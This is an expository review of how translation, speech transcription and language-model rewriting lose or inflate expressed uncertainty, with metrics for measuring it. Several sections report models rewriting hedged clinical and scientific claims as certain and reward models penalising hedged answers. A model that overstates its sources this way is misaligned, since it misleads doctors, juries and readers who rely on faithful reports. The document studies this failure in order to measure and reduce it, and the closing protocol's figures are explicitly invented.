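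A faithful Japanese translation of "my mother is cold" contains a hedge that the English lacks. A literal translation back into English, "my mother seems cold", would make the speaker sound less certain than they were. Comparing hedge counts would give the wrong result in both directions.

Models don't always follow the Japanese rule. In *Inconsistent Tokenizations Cause Language Models to be Perplexed by Japanese Grammar*, Gambardella, Kojima and colleagues (2025) had two small models translate each of four sentences about a mother's feelings 100 times. Llama 3 used an expression like "seems" in 32 translations of "embarrassed" and in none of "cold", "lonely" or "in pain". Weblab, a model adapted for Japanese, used one in 90 translations of "embarrassed", 47 of "cold" and none of the other two. The researchers think that the way models split Japanese words into tokens makes some of the required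 endings very improbable. If so, a model may leave out an evidential for reasons unrelated to how certain the source is.

Hedges can also express politeness. Terranova and colleagues cite linguistic research finding that Japanese speakers often soften statements to avoid sounding too assertive, while speakers of German, Mandarin and Hindi tend to use more strengthening words. Translating every softener literally may make a confident Japanese speaker seem unsure to an English reader. A good translator may therefore leave out a hedge to give the new reader the same impression of certainty that the original reader had.

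This argument for flexibility is reasonable for a business letter, but translators could also use it to excuse almost any deletion. A translator who drops "I think" as mere politeness has judged the speaker's state of mind without the reader knowing. In a medical history or a witness statement, it is safer to keep the hedge and note that it may be conventional.

### Meaning carried by the voice

In speech, a pause or a change of tone can settle a meaning that the written words leave open. *Speech is More Than Words* (2024) gives the example "John laughed at the party". A pause after "laughed" means that John laughed while at the party, which in German is "John lachte während der Party". A pause after "at" means that he was mocking the party, which is "John lachte über die Party". A rising tone can also turn a statement into a question, which changes how certain the speaker sounds.

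The researchers had GPT-4o write sentences of this kind and translate both meanings into German, Spanish and Japanese. Speech software then read each sentence aloud twice, once for each meaning. To pass the stricter version of the test, a system had to match both recordings with the right translations, so a system that always preferred the more common meaning would fail.

The systems' internal representations often captured the difference in the voice, but frequently too weakly to change the translation. Systems that translated directly from the sound did better than those that first made a transcript. Some intonation survived in transcripts, depending on how the recogniser wrote the words. For instance, a question mark can preserve a rising tone. The recordings were synthetic and the systems date from 2024, so the results are little evidence of how well current models would translate real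 conversations.

### Interpreters and translated recordings

A court interpreter who hears an ambiguous answer can ask for clarification, with the judge's permission. Language models can ask too, but they rarely do unless trained or told to, according to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), a study of question answering.

A court interpreter can ask a witness to clarify, but may still lose the witness's hedges. Leaving out a hesitation or an "I think" can make a halting answer sound confident, and jurors who don't speak the witness's language have little chance of noticing. Keeping every "um" doesn't fully solve this, because interpreters also hesitate while searching for words, and jurors may mistake that hesitation for the witness's.

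Secret recordings in a foreign language, like those in the Butera case, are even harder to translate. The speakers aren't there to answer questions, and the translator has to decide what they said before deciding what it means. Jurors are usually advised to trust their own hearing over the transcript, but that doesn't help if they can't understand the words. There is also less for priming to influence, since they must simply accept the translation.

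A jury could then treat a translator's forced choice as evidence. The Turkish pronoun "o", like the Finnish "hän", means "he" or "she". If two people on a recording discuss what "o" did with the money, a translator who writes "he" may seem to rule out a female suspect the speakers meant. Writing "[he or she]" is clumsy, but it shows the jury that the pronoun could refer to a man or a woman.

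## Why models raise the certainty of what they rewrite

Grammar forces some of the losses of uncertainty in translation, and missing sound accounts for many of those in transcription. Neither explains why a model rewrites an English "may be" as "is", because the model could copy the hedge from the source.

Researchers have suggested several explanations. The model may fail to recognise hedges, or replace the author's view of a claim with its own. It may imitate a genre such as science news, or drop hedges to save words. Its developers may have unintentionally trained it to sound decisive. Several of these could be true at once. Belem and colleagues tested some of them but left the question open.

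### Whether models recognise hedges

A model might turn "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia" because it can't distinguish the two levels of certainty. Du and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash could make such distinctions, using 500 diagnoses from their clinical benchmark, 100 from each of its five levels of certainty. For each diagnosis, they gave the model a short passage, the name of the diagnosis and definitions of the levels. They asked it to quote the words that showed how certain the diagnosis was, then choose a level.

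It chose correctly 78.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It did a similar task with two to five diagnoses at once. These are its F1 scores for each level, out of 100:

| Level | One diagnosis at a time | Two to five at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Probably present | 72.2 | 82.7 |
| Possibly present | 67.0 | 76.2 |
| Indeterminate | 83.1 | 79.9 |
| Mentioned only as something to check | 76.1 | 71.3 |

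The model scored lowest on "possible" when it was given one diagnosis at a time, but the score rose when it was given other diagnoses for comparison. Part of the difficulty was therefore probably where to set the boundary between "possible" and "probable". Some of the apparent errors may also come from mistakes in the benchmark's labels.

When models raise the certainty of a diagnosis, they usually state it as fact. In the benchmark's rewriting tasks with basic prompts, they stated about 40% of the retained diagnoses outright and moved only 4% to 6% part of the way towards certainty, for example from "possible pneumonia" to "probable pneumonia". Confusing neighbouring levels of certainty therefore can't explain most of the increase. Du and colleagues conclude that models can identify uncertainty but don't prioritise preserving it.

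The recognition test was easier than rewriting, though, because the prompt named the diagnosis and asked how certain it was. A model could still miss the same word when condensing a long note.

Other evidence also suggests that recent models can interpret hedges. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick estimated how likely a speaker thought a statement was, and its estimates rose sensibly as the speaker's wording went from "unlikely" to "almost certain". Older models had more trouble. Liao and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which ChatGPT was particularly poor at classifying hedged causal claims.

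Models don't lack words for doubt either. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 essays by language models with 150 by people. The models used twice as many expressions that sound hesitant without identifying any real uncertainty. The prompt had asked the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, which may have encouraged this.

### Whether models substitute their own beliefs

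If a model has learned from other texts that a claim is true, it might treat the author's "may" as unnecessary. Belem and colleagues tested this on their 397 scientific findings. The researchers asked models how strongly they supported or opposed each claim, combined the answers into a single score, and compared it with how much the claim's certainty changed when the model rewrote it.

They measured the relationship with Kendall's tau, which compares the findings two at a time. Leaving ties aside:

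tau = share of pairs in the same order on both measures − share in the opposite order

A pair of findings is in the same order if certainty rose more for the one the model believes more strongly. Tau was about −0.1, meaning that roughly 45% of pairs were in the same order and 55% in the opposite order. If belief drove the changes, tau would be clearly positive.

This is good evidence against a strong effect of belief, but noise could hide a weak one. The judge's certainty scores had a tau of only 0.47 with the average human rating, and a model's stated opinion may not capture everything that influences its writing.

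The radiology results are also a problem for this explanation. A model can't check whether a particular patient has fluid around the lungs, yet most of the models inflated the certainty of such findings. They may still have relied on general patterns, such as which conditions usually occur together.

Belem and colleagues suggest a related explanation for why single scientific sentences changed more often than radiology ones. Scientific findings are general claims that may resemble sentences in a model's training data, so the model may reproduce a familiar, more confident wording. This could happen whether or not the model represents the claim as true. Researchers could test this explanation with findings about invented drugs or species.

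A model's beliefs may matter more when the task calls for judgment, as when GPT-6 Astra retracted overstated claims while preparing papers for peer review.

### Whether models copy a genre

Science news often presents tentative findings as discoveries, and models are trained on a lot of it. In the Irvine experiments, an average of 26.7% of rewrites were more certain than their source when models were asked for a paraphrase, compared with 39.7% when they were asked for a news sentence. The share that were less certain was about 24% for paraphrases and 25% for news. The true effect of asking for news may be larger, because only the paraphrase prompt told models to avoid copying phrases from the source.

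Imitating journalists can't fully explain why the models raise certainty, because they distorted it more often than human-written news reports of the same findings did. The models also inflated claims when the prompt didn't mention news. Scientists and radiologists hedge by convention, so a model that copied their style should have kept more of the hedges.

Plain-language writing for patients could be another genre that discourages hedging. Du and colleagues suggest that models learned from texts whose writers had removed hedges for simplicity, and the models' versions for patients did keep fewer hedges than their summaries for clinicians. But in the Irvine experiments, four of the five models changed the certainty of radiology sentences less often when simplifying them for patients than when paraphrasing them. The simplification prompt told the models to preserve all clinical information,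 so a clear instruction may counteract a genre's tendency to drop hedges.

### Whether shortening removes the hedges

A sentence usually still makes sense without its hedges. In an invented example, "The results suggest that the drug may reduce pain" can be cut from nine words to four, as "The drug reduces pain." The shorter version still links the drug to pain relief but loses the hedges "suggest" and "may."

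Belem and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects of length and task. It predicted increases in certainty from the relative change in length, how close the rewrite stayed to the source's meaning, which model wrote it, and whether the task was rewriting news. Shorter rewrites were more likely to gain certainty (length coefficient −0.96), but rewriting news still had a clear effect after controlling for the other predictors (0.74).

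The regression can't show that the models dropped hedges to save words. Deleting a hedge shortens a sentence, so length and certainty would be somewhat linked even if the models had no tendency to shorten text.

The news rewrites that gained certainty at nearly the same length as their sources show that a sentence can become more certain without getting shorter. The model may still have deleted a hedge, since it can drop "may" and add a word elsewhere. Models can also raise certainty by replacing a hedge with a stronger phrase. During repeated paraphrasing of one radiology report, the statement that a shadow "could represent an early pneumonia" became "infiltrates are suggested by" and then "infiltration is evidenced by".

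The clinical benchmark is also evidence against a simple link between shortening a text and raising its certainty. Its handover summaries were supposed to be concise, yet they kept the right level of certainty more often than the patient versions did, for every model and prompt. The scoring program may explain part of this difference, because it probably missed some plain-language hedges.

Even a model with no preference for confident text might raise certainty more often than it lowers it, because small, careless edits may be more likely to strengthen a claim than to weaken it. To check their judge, the Irvine team had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro make findings more or less certain with as few edits as possible. The models typically needed two word changes to make a finding more certain and three or four to make it less certain.

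### Whether training rewards decisive answers

Developers usually fine-tune a base model on example answers and then train it further on preferences. In the classic method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would choose. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly. If people tend to reject hedged answers, or the reward model gives them lower scores, the language model learns to avoid hedges.

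*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined how models from 2023 and earlier expressed certainty when answering questions, where any doubt is the model's own rather than a source's. Base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty, while versions trained on human preferences used more expressions of certainty. A GPT-3 model fine-tuned only on example answers behaved like the base model, which suggests that the change came with preference training.

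They also gave a public reward model answers to questions about capital cities that began in different ways:

| Type of answer | Invented example | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "It's Paris." | 4.03 |
| Strengthened | "I'm certain it's Paris." | 0.82 |
| Hedged | "I think it's Paris." | −1.86 |

The human comparisons used to train that reward model showed a much smaller bias. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the answers people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Some of that gap may be reasonable, since an answer that sounds unsure may also be worse. The raters also slightly preferred plain statements to emphatically certain ones.

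That preference for plain statements fits the loss of hedges in rewriting, since deleting a hedge often leaves a plain statement. Readers also take plain statements as confident. In a small experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on them nearly 90% of the time, about as often as they relied on answers with "I'm certain".

Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one from the 2024 study, by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. All five preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

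Fein and colleagues could reduce this bias without retraining. They compared the reward model's internal activity, a list of numbers, for hedged and plain versions of the same answers. The average difference, scaled to a length of 1, gives a direction p that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the activity h before the model calculated its score:

new h = h − (p · h) × p

The corrected reward models tended to score plain answers higher when they could identify the right answer, and hedged answers higher when they couldn't. That is sensible for question answering, but a rewrite should keep the source's uncertainty even when the reward model can identify the right answer.

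Training can also penalise hedges indirectly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that penalising long answers, a common way to stop models from rambling, also removes hedges, though it doesn't test this directly. If so, preference training would be one reason that models drop hedges when they shorten text.

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to compare answers, and these models can penalize hedges as well. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed confidently worded versions of 504 research papers. All three gave lower scores to versions with added hedges.

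But preference training can also increase hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about images. After training on another model's preferences, it used "seems to" about four times as often and "appears to" about twice as often. Whether preference training increases or reduces hedging therefore depends on the preferences used, which may help explain why some models in the rewriting experiments lowered certainty.

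Later training may also matter. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed one open model, Tülu 3, through its stages of training. Confident wrong answers became more common at each stage and ended at 3.83%, 13.7 times the base model's rate. The last stage, which rewards answers that pass a software check, increased them by a further 37%. Bias among human raters can't directly explain that increase, because the checks don't depend on human preferences.

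### A weak mechanism for expressing doubt

Another possibility is that models write confidently by default and need a particular internal signal to express doubt. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, a small model, using puzzles about hidden objects. If a pencil is in one of three boxes and the story rules out only one, the correct answer is that it "might" be in either of the other two. The model gave a definite answer in 14% of such cases.

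The researchers then looked for features (patterns of internal activity) that pushed the model towards words such as "might". Strengthening just 20 of these features corrected 32 of 34 overconfident answers. Suppressing the same 20 cut correct expressions of doubt from 99% to zero. By contrast, suppressing the 20 features most associated with certainty had no effect on the model's definite answers.

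If rewriting works the same way, the model could drop a hedge whenever this signal is too weak, even if it understood the source. But rewriting may work differently, because the model can copy a hedge from the source, whereas in the puzzles it had to work out the doubt for itself. The study also doesn't show whether the imbalance was already in the base model. Strengthening the features wouldn't be a safe fix, because it also hedged statements that didn't need it, changing "someone can start a fire" to "someone could start a fire".

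### Experiments that could separate the causes

Of the possible causes, poor recognition and the model's own beliefs have the weakest evidence. Genre and shortening contribute, but neither explains all of the increase in certainty. Preference training is a plausible cause, but the main evidence for it comes from question answering rather than rewriting.

The most direct test would give the same rewriting task to one model at every stage of its training. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used this design to study how similar models' answers are, with public versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 from each stage. For certainty, the results might point to different causes:

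| Where inflation first appears | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Base model | Habits learned from ordinary text, including genres |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | The way those examples treat hedges |
| After preference training | The preferences of the raters or judges |
| After training with checkable answers | Rewards for definite answers |

Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so researchers usually show them a few completed examples. Those examples could teach the model to keep or drop hedges. Every version of the model would need to see the same examples, and the researchers could repeat the test with examples that contain no hedges.

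Preference training could be partly responsible even when a base model inflates certainty. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that recent base models may have learned from the output of other language models, so they could have picked up the habits of preference-trained models.

Researchers could also test the effect of preferences alone by training two copies of a model on the same pairs of rewrites, rewarding one for keeping the source's hedges and the other for removing them. They could then give both copies fixed word limits and ask each for news and technical prose, to see how much length and genre still matter.

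## How to measure whether uncertainty survives

Any experiment on these causes needs a score that falls when a rewrite loses doubt, but the usual scores barely change. Du and colleagues applied BERTScore, a common measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, to their clinical rewrites. The score was around 82% for every model, task and prompt, although the share of retained diagnoses stated with the right level of certainty ranged from 34% to 63%. "Possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" are similar in meaning, so losing the hedge hardly changes a general similarity score.

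### What a wrong word should cost

For transcripts, word error rate charges as much for a marked gap as for a wrong word, so a guess never scores worse than a gap. A simple alternative gives one point for a right word, nothing for a blank, and a penalty of c for a wrong word:

score = right words − c × wrong words

The penalty for each wrong word, c, affects which of two Whisper transcripts scores higher in *Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio*. The March transcript had 21 right words and no wrong ones, so it scores 21 whatever the penalty. The June transcript had 58 right and 22 wrong, so it scores 58 − 22c. March scores higher when c is above 37/22, or about 1.7.

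| Penalty c | March | June | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 | 47 | 33% |
| 1 | 21 | 36 | 50% |
| 3 | 21 | −8 | 75% |
| 9 | 21 | −140 | 90% |

The last column shows how to choose c. A guess with probability p of being right scores p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c). Someone who wants to search old meetings for a topic might accept words that are only 33% likely to be right. A court that wanted every word to be at least 90% likely to be right would set c at 9.

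This score is still too kind to the March transcript, because it treats unmarked omissions as blanks.

### RAS and training to mark gaps

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, propose a score that distinguishes marked gaps from unmarked ones. Their recogniser can write a placeholder, which may cover one word or several, and the Reliability-Aware Score (RAS) is:

RAS = (right words − ordinary errors − α × words under placeholders) / words spoken

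Ordinary errors are wrong words, added words and unmarked omissions. A placeholder where nobody spoke also incurs a penalty of α. A perfect transcript scores 1.

The researchers chose α with a listening test. For each recording, participants saw the correct transcript and two imperfect ones, one with recognition errors and the other with placeholders replacing those errors and a few correct words. The 42 participants made 980 choices about which version was more reliable, and an α of 0.5064 best fitted their choices. A marked gap therefore counts about half as much as a wrong word or an unmarked omission.

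Suppose the speaker in the invented recording said, "I think Mark phoned Daniel when he reached the stadium." If everything else is right, the ten-word sentence scores as follows:

| Last word in the transcript | Word error rate | RAS |
|---|---|---|
| "stadium" | 0% | 1.00 |
| placeholder | 10% | 0.85 |
| "station" | 10% | 0.80 |
| nothing | 10% | 0.80 |

RAS still encourages a lot of guessing. A right guess adds 1 and a wrong one subtracts 1, so a guess with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average. A placeholder scores −0.5064, so guessing is better whenever p is above about 25%. The simpler scheme would have the same threshold with a penalty of only 0.33 for a wrong word. Whisper's June transcript would therefore score higher than the March one on RAS even if both had marked all their gaps.

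The listening test may have made the score too lenient. Participants could see the correct transcript, so a wrong word couldn't mislead them. People relying on one imperfect transcript might object more strongly to a plausible error.

Huang and colleagues then trained Whisper-Tiny, a very small version of Whisper, to use the placeholder:

1. They ran it on recordings with known words, replaced its errors with placeholders, and trained it to produce the resulting transcripts.
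2. They had it write eight transcripts of each recording and trained it to favour those with a higher RAS than the others.

For comparison, they also took the original model's transcripts and replaced the words in which it had low confidence:

| Recordings | Original | Low-confidence words replaced | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear English audiobooks | 0.860 | 0.865 | 0.881 |
| Speech mixing English and Mandarin | −0.109 | −0.065 | 0.479 |

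Training helped more in noise, raising RAS by 0.266 when the noise was as powerful as the speech, compared with 0.021 on clear audiobooks.

Better recognition could account for about half of the rise in RAS on mixed speech. The share of words the model got right rose from 59% to 74%, and each extra correct word can add 2 to the total because it earns a point and removes an error. The printed score of 0.479 is slightly inconsistent with the components listed beside it, which give 0.445.

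The second stage of training made the model less cautious on this speech. It raised the share of correct words from 65% to 74%, but also raised the total penalty for errors and gaps, because the model replaced some placeholders with wrong guesses. This is expected, since RAS favours any guess with more than a 25% chance of being right.

This model may also output a placeholder for speech that people can understand, because the first stage put placeholders wherever Whisper-Tiny had made a mistake, including in clear speech that a bilingual listener would follow easily. A placeholder is therefore a useful warning that the recogniser would probably fail, but someone still needs to listen to find out whether the speech is intelligible.

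### Four ways to detect a changed hedge

The simplest way to check a rewritten text is to use a word list to count the hedges in it and in the source. This takes almost no effort, and anyone can trace the result to the words counted. But a count doesn't measure the strength of the hedges. In one example from Belem and colleagues, a radiologist described a finding as "concerning for pneumonia", and a model changed this to "indicating a strong likelihood of pneumonia". Both phrases express doubt, so the number of hedges is the same, but the second is more confident.

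A classifier trained on sentences that people have rated for certainty can score both the source and the rewrite. Subtracting the source's score from the rewrite's should show any change. Belem's team tested this on scientific findings that two language models had minimally edited to sound more or less certain. On a scale from −2 to 2, one classifier gave the weakened findings a median change of −1.03, but the strengthened ones only 0.04.

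The classifiers scored hedged statements so close to the maximum that the scores could barely rise when the wording became more certain. One classifier gave a certainty score of 0.997 out of 1 to a statement that findings "suggested the importance" of liver disease, and 0.999 when the wording was changed to "strongly support the importance". A developer using such a classifier would detect deflation but miss much of the inflation. This may be one reason the team's second scorer, also a trained classifier, found less distortion in news rewrites than the main judge did.

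Cue-by-cue matching, used in Du's clinical benchmark, checks whether each hedge in the source stays with its claim in the rewrite. It can count omitted claims separately from lost hedges, but it can wrongly count a hedge as lost when it misses a paraphrase.

Kolagar and Zarcone (2024), in *Aligning Uncertainty*, tried a looser kind of matching on GPT-4's summaries of 150 articles from an education website and a personal blog. GPT-4 also labelled expressions of uncertainty in both texts with one of five types, such as belief or condition. Software then found the part of the article most similar to each labelled part of the summary and checked whether it had the same type of label:

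- precision = matched labels in the summaries / all labels in the summaries = 426/632 = 67%
- recall = matched labels in the summaries / labels in the matching parts of the articles = 426/865 = 49%

The summaries were less than a quarter as long as the articles and had to leave out many claims, so a recall of 49% doesn't mean that GPT-4 made the other half more certain. A match also doesn't prove that the doubt survived, because "may" and "probably" can have the same label despite their different strengths. The labels themselves were unreliable, since GPT-4's accuracy on two new articles was about 80% even after two linguists had corrected 15 articles and GPT-4 had revised its work using their explanations.

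The fourth method is paired judgment, in which a judge sees both texts, as in the Irvine experiments. The judge there, GPT-5.4 mini, compared every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If it chose opposite texts, the pair counted as having no difference. In an early test with three possible answers, it judged 300 pairs whose relationship the researchers had set in advance:

| Edited text was meant to be | Rated more certain | Rated less certain | Rated equal | Inconsistent when reordered |
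|---|---|---|---|---|
| More certain | 91 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Less certain | 0 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Equally certain | 9 | 4 | 62 | 25 |

The judge was very good at recognising real changes, but it also reported a change in 13 of the 100 pairs that were supposed to be equal. If it performed like this on ordinary rewrites, the true rate of distortion would be roughly:

true rate = (reported rate − 0.13) / (0.95 − 0.13)

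Here 0.95 is the share of real changes it detected. A reported rate of 50% would then mean a true rate of about 45%, but a reported rate of 12.5%, such as GPT-5.4 nano's when simplifying single radiology sentences, could be all false alarms. This is a rough guide, because the final judge used a five-point scale and ordinary rewrites differ more from their sources than these edited pairs did.

The false alarms also included more rises (9) than falls (4), which could exaggerate a tendency towards certainty. But that difference could easily be chance, and the judge missed more real rises than real falls, which would have the opposite effect.

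The judge's individual verdicts can also be hard to defend. A radiologist wrote that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude on this study". A model rewrote this to say that it was "difficult to determine" from the scan whether there was any fluid, and the judge rated the rewrite as clearly more certain.

Paired judgments are still the best of the four methods for detecting small changes in a claim's strength. They work best alongside cue-by-cue matching, which can identify the claim and show whether the rewrite omitted it.

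### What to conclude when readers disagree

Belem and colleagues also compared the final judge with people. They recruited 138 adults in the United States with at least an undergraduate degree and kept 129 after quality checks. Each person compared 20 pairs from a set of 240, so each pair received about 11 ratings.

The participants agreed only weakly, with a score of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's ratings matched the average human rating more closely than a typical participant's ratings matched the average of the others (Kendall's tau of 0.47 versus 0.34).

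Low agreement makes a single person's rating unreliable, but an average can still be informative. If 0.25 is treated as the reliability r of one rating, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For 11 ratings, this is about 0.79. Averaging partly cancels out random differences between people, so researchers can use averages to compare models or prompts over hundreds of rewrites. A single verdict from a reader or a judge can't establish that a particular rewrite is unfaithful.

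The correlation also doesn't validate the reported rates of distortion. The judge and the participants ranked the pairs similarly, from most certainty lost to most gained, but they may draw the line between "no clear difference" and "slightly more confident" in different places. Moving that line could change the distortion rate a lot without changing the ranking. The finding that one model distorts certainty more than another is therefore more secure than the finding that it does so in 60% of cases.

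Some of the disagreement probably arose because the differences were small. When three of the researchers rated 150 of the specially edited pairs, their agreement was about 0.74 for pairs meant to differ and 0.22 for pairs meant to be equal. Careful readers who agree about a large change can still disagree about a small one, such as whether "may serve" is weaker than "could function as".

### What a change in probability costs

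To calculate how much harm a changed hedge does, researchers first have to turn it into a number. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, based their scale on a 2022 analysis of how people interpret such phrases:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Unlikely | 20% to 30% |
| Possible | 40% to 55% |
| Likely | 55% to 70% |
| Very likely | 80% to 90% |
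| Certain | 90% to 100% |

Readers disagree more than these neat bands suggest. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025), people rated the confidence of 10,000 sentences from 0 to 100, with five ratings for each sentence. The researchers discarded about three-quarters of the 50,000 ratings, keeping only those close to the average of people who had reliably followed the instructions. A small model trained on such ratings could predict a sentence's average score with a typical error of about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5. But individual readers vary much more than the filtered averages, so the error in predicting any one reader's rating would be larger.

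Language models used to judge whether uncertainty survives can also confuse what a speaker believes with what is true. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belém, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) found that seven of ten models converted phrases such as "probably" into numbers much as people do. However, their answers depended much more than people's on whether the statement was true. A model could therefore overlook a lost hedge because it has learned that the claim is correct. Test sentences about invented patients or drugs would avoid this problem.

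Once a hedge has a number, the Brier score can measure the cost of changing it. This score is the squared difference between a stated probability q and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If the claim is true with probability p, the expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term of the result, p(1 − p), is the uncertainty that remains even if the stated probability is exactly right. The second, (q − p)², is the penalty for stating q instead of p.

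Suppose that when a doctor writes "possible pneumonia", the patient has pneumonia 45% of the time. A reader who takes the phrase to mean 45% has an expected score of about 0.25. If a summary leaves out "possible" and the reader assumes 95%, the expected score worsens by (0.95 − 0.45)², or 0.25, which roughly doubles it. If the summary uses "likely" instead and the reader assumes 65%, the score worsens by only 0.04.

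Because the penalty is the square of the change in probability, small steps in the same direction add up quickly. If five rewrites each raise the probability by 10 percentage points, from 45% to 95%, the penalty relative to the original grows from 0.01 after the first rewrite to 0.25 after the fifth. Comparing each version only with the previous one would give a penalty of 0.01 every time.

Squaring also prevents opposite errors from cancelling. If a model raises half of the probabilities by 20 points and lowers the other half by 20, the average change is zero but the average squared change is 0.04. This matters for the prompts that made upward and downward shifts about equally common without eliminating either.

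The calculation assumes that the source is well calibrated. If 80% of the cases this doctor calls "possible" pneumonia are pneumonia, a summary that changes the word to "very likely" will improve the Brier score but misreport what the doctor said. A measure of whether uncertainty is preserved should therefore compare q with the probability the source expresses.

The Brier score also penalizes overestimates and underestimates of a probability equally, but a missed blood clot and an unnecessary scan do different amounts of harm. A hospital would have to weigh those outcomes separately.

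### Why a model's own confidence is the wrong target

Much recent research on "faithful" uncertainty concerns whether a model's wording matches its own confidence. Researchers usually estimate that confidence by asking the same question several times and measuring how often the answers contradict each other. Eikema and colleagues use this score:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |certainty expressed − model's confidence|

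If a model is asked ten times who directed a film and gives one name six times and other names the other four times, its confidence in the first name is about 60%, so it should say "likely". Eikema and colleagues trained models on their own answers after adding hedges that matched these percentages. On questions about little-known facts, this training raised one version of the open model OLMo 2 from 0.52 to 0.78 on an averaged form of the score, where 0.5 means that wording and confidence are unrelated. Asking the original model to express uncertainty raised its score only to 0.58.

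This score is useful when a model answers from its own knowledge, but it can give the wrong result for a summary. Suppose a medical report contains "possible pneumonia" and a model correctly repeats the phrase in all ten summaries it writes. The summaries don't contradict each other, so the model's estimated confidence is 100%. But "possible" expresses only about 50% confidence, so the faithfulness score is only 0.5. If the model instead writes "pneumonia" all ten times, its wording matches its estimated confidence and it scores 1.

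For a rewrite, the model's confidence should be replaced with the certainty of the source:

preservation = 1 − average of |certainty in the output − certainty in the source|

The correct summary would then score 1 and the inflated one about 0.5. Omitted claims need a separate count, because the output expresses no certainty about them to compare with the source.

Research on models' own confidence also shows why a fixed dictionary of hedges isn't enough. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) measured 13 models' average confidence when they used particular phrases, then used those averages to predict the models' confidence in new answers containing the same phrases. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 11 percentage points on the same kind of task and 26 points on a different kind. Even if "I think" means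 roughly 70% in a model's answers about history, it may not mean that in its answers about mathematics.

Better prompts can help models express their own doubt faithfully. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models and found that instructions to reflect on their confidence improved this faithfulness by up to 61%. Some existing methods for matching confidence to factual accuracy made it worse. Neither kind of method directly trains a model to keep a source's hedges, so success with either would not show that a summary keeps them.

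Sometimes an output needs to express both the doubt stated in the source and doubt about what the source says. If a scanned report is hard to read, a summary could say, "The report says 'possible pneumonia', but the word 'possible' is unclear." If the summary said only "perhaps pneumonia", the reader couldn't tell whether to examine the patient again or find a cleaner copy of the report.

### A proposed protocol

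The following protocol is a proposal that combines the strengths of these methods. All the results in it are invented.

**Matched sources.** Researchers write 200 pairs of short reports about invented patients. The two reports in each pair are identical except that one hedges a diagnosis and the other states it outright. A model summarises all 400, and several readers classify what happened to each diagnosis:

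| Result | Hedged in the source | Definite in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Kept at the same certainty | 100 | 166 |
| Inflated | 48 | 2 |
| Deflated | 8 | 8 |
| Omitted | 40 | 20 |
| Unclear | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

The "unclear" row ensures that every claim is counted, unlike in the clinical benchmark, where up to 16% of the retained diagnoses had no reported outcome. If the readers also compare some pairs of texts known to be equally certain, the researchers can estimate how many of the reported changes are false alarms.

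The model preserved the doubt in 50% of the hedged diagnoses. This figure would rise to 62.5% if we counted only the hedged diagnoses that appeared in the summaries, and to 66.5% if we combined both columns. Neither of these higher figures would show that the model omitted hedged diagnoses twice as often as definite ones.

Matched sources also show how far to trust a definite statement in a summary. Suppose 40 of the 48 inflated diagnoses lost their hedges completely. The summaries then contain 208 definite diagnoses, 40 from hedged sources and 168 from definite ones. About 19% of the definite diagnoses were therefore originally uncertain. This share would be higher in a hospital whose reports contained more hedged diagnoses than definite ones.

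**Unintelligible speech with known words.** Speakers wear microphones close to their mouths while a phone across a noisy room records the same conversation. The close recording supplies the correct words, much as the video and a speaker's help did for Loakes. Ten people then transcribe the phone recording without seeing a draft. The test uses 100 words that all ten got right and 100 that none of them did:

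| Result | System A, clear | System A, unintelligible | System B, clear | System B, unintelligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 96 | 12 | 88 | 5 |
| Wrong | 3 | 48 | 2 | 10 |
| Marked gap | 1 | 30 | 10 | 80 |
| Missing without a mark | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

System A has a lower word error rate than system B (46% against 53.5%), but their RAS scores are almost equal, at 0.16 and 0.15. On the simpler penalty score, B scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong word is more than about 0.4 points. With a penalty of 3, A scores −45 and B scores 57. Because the counts are reported separately, a court and a podcast producer can choose different systems from the same test.

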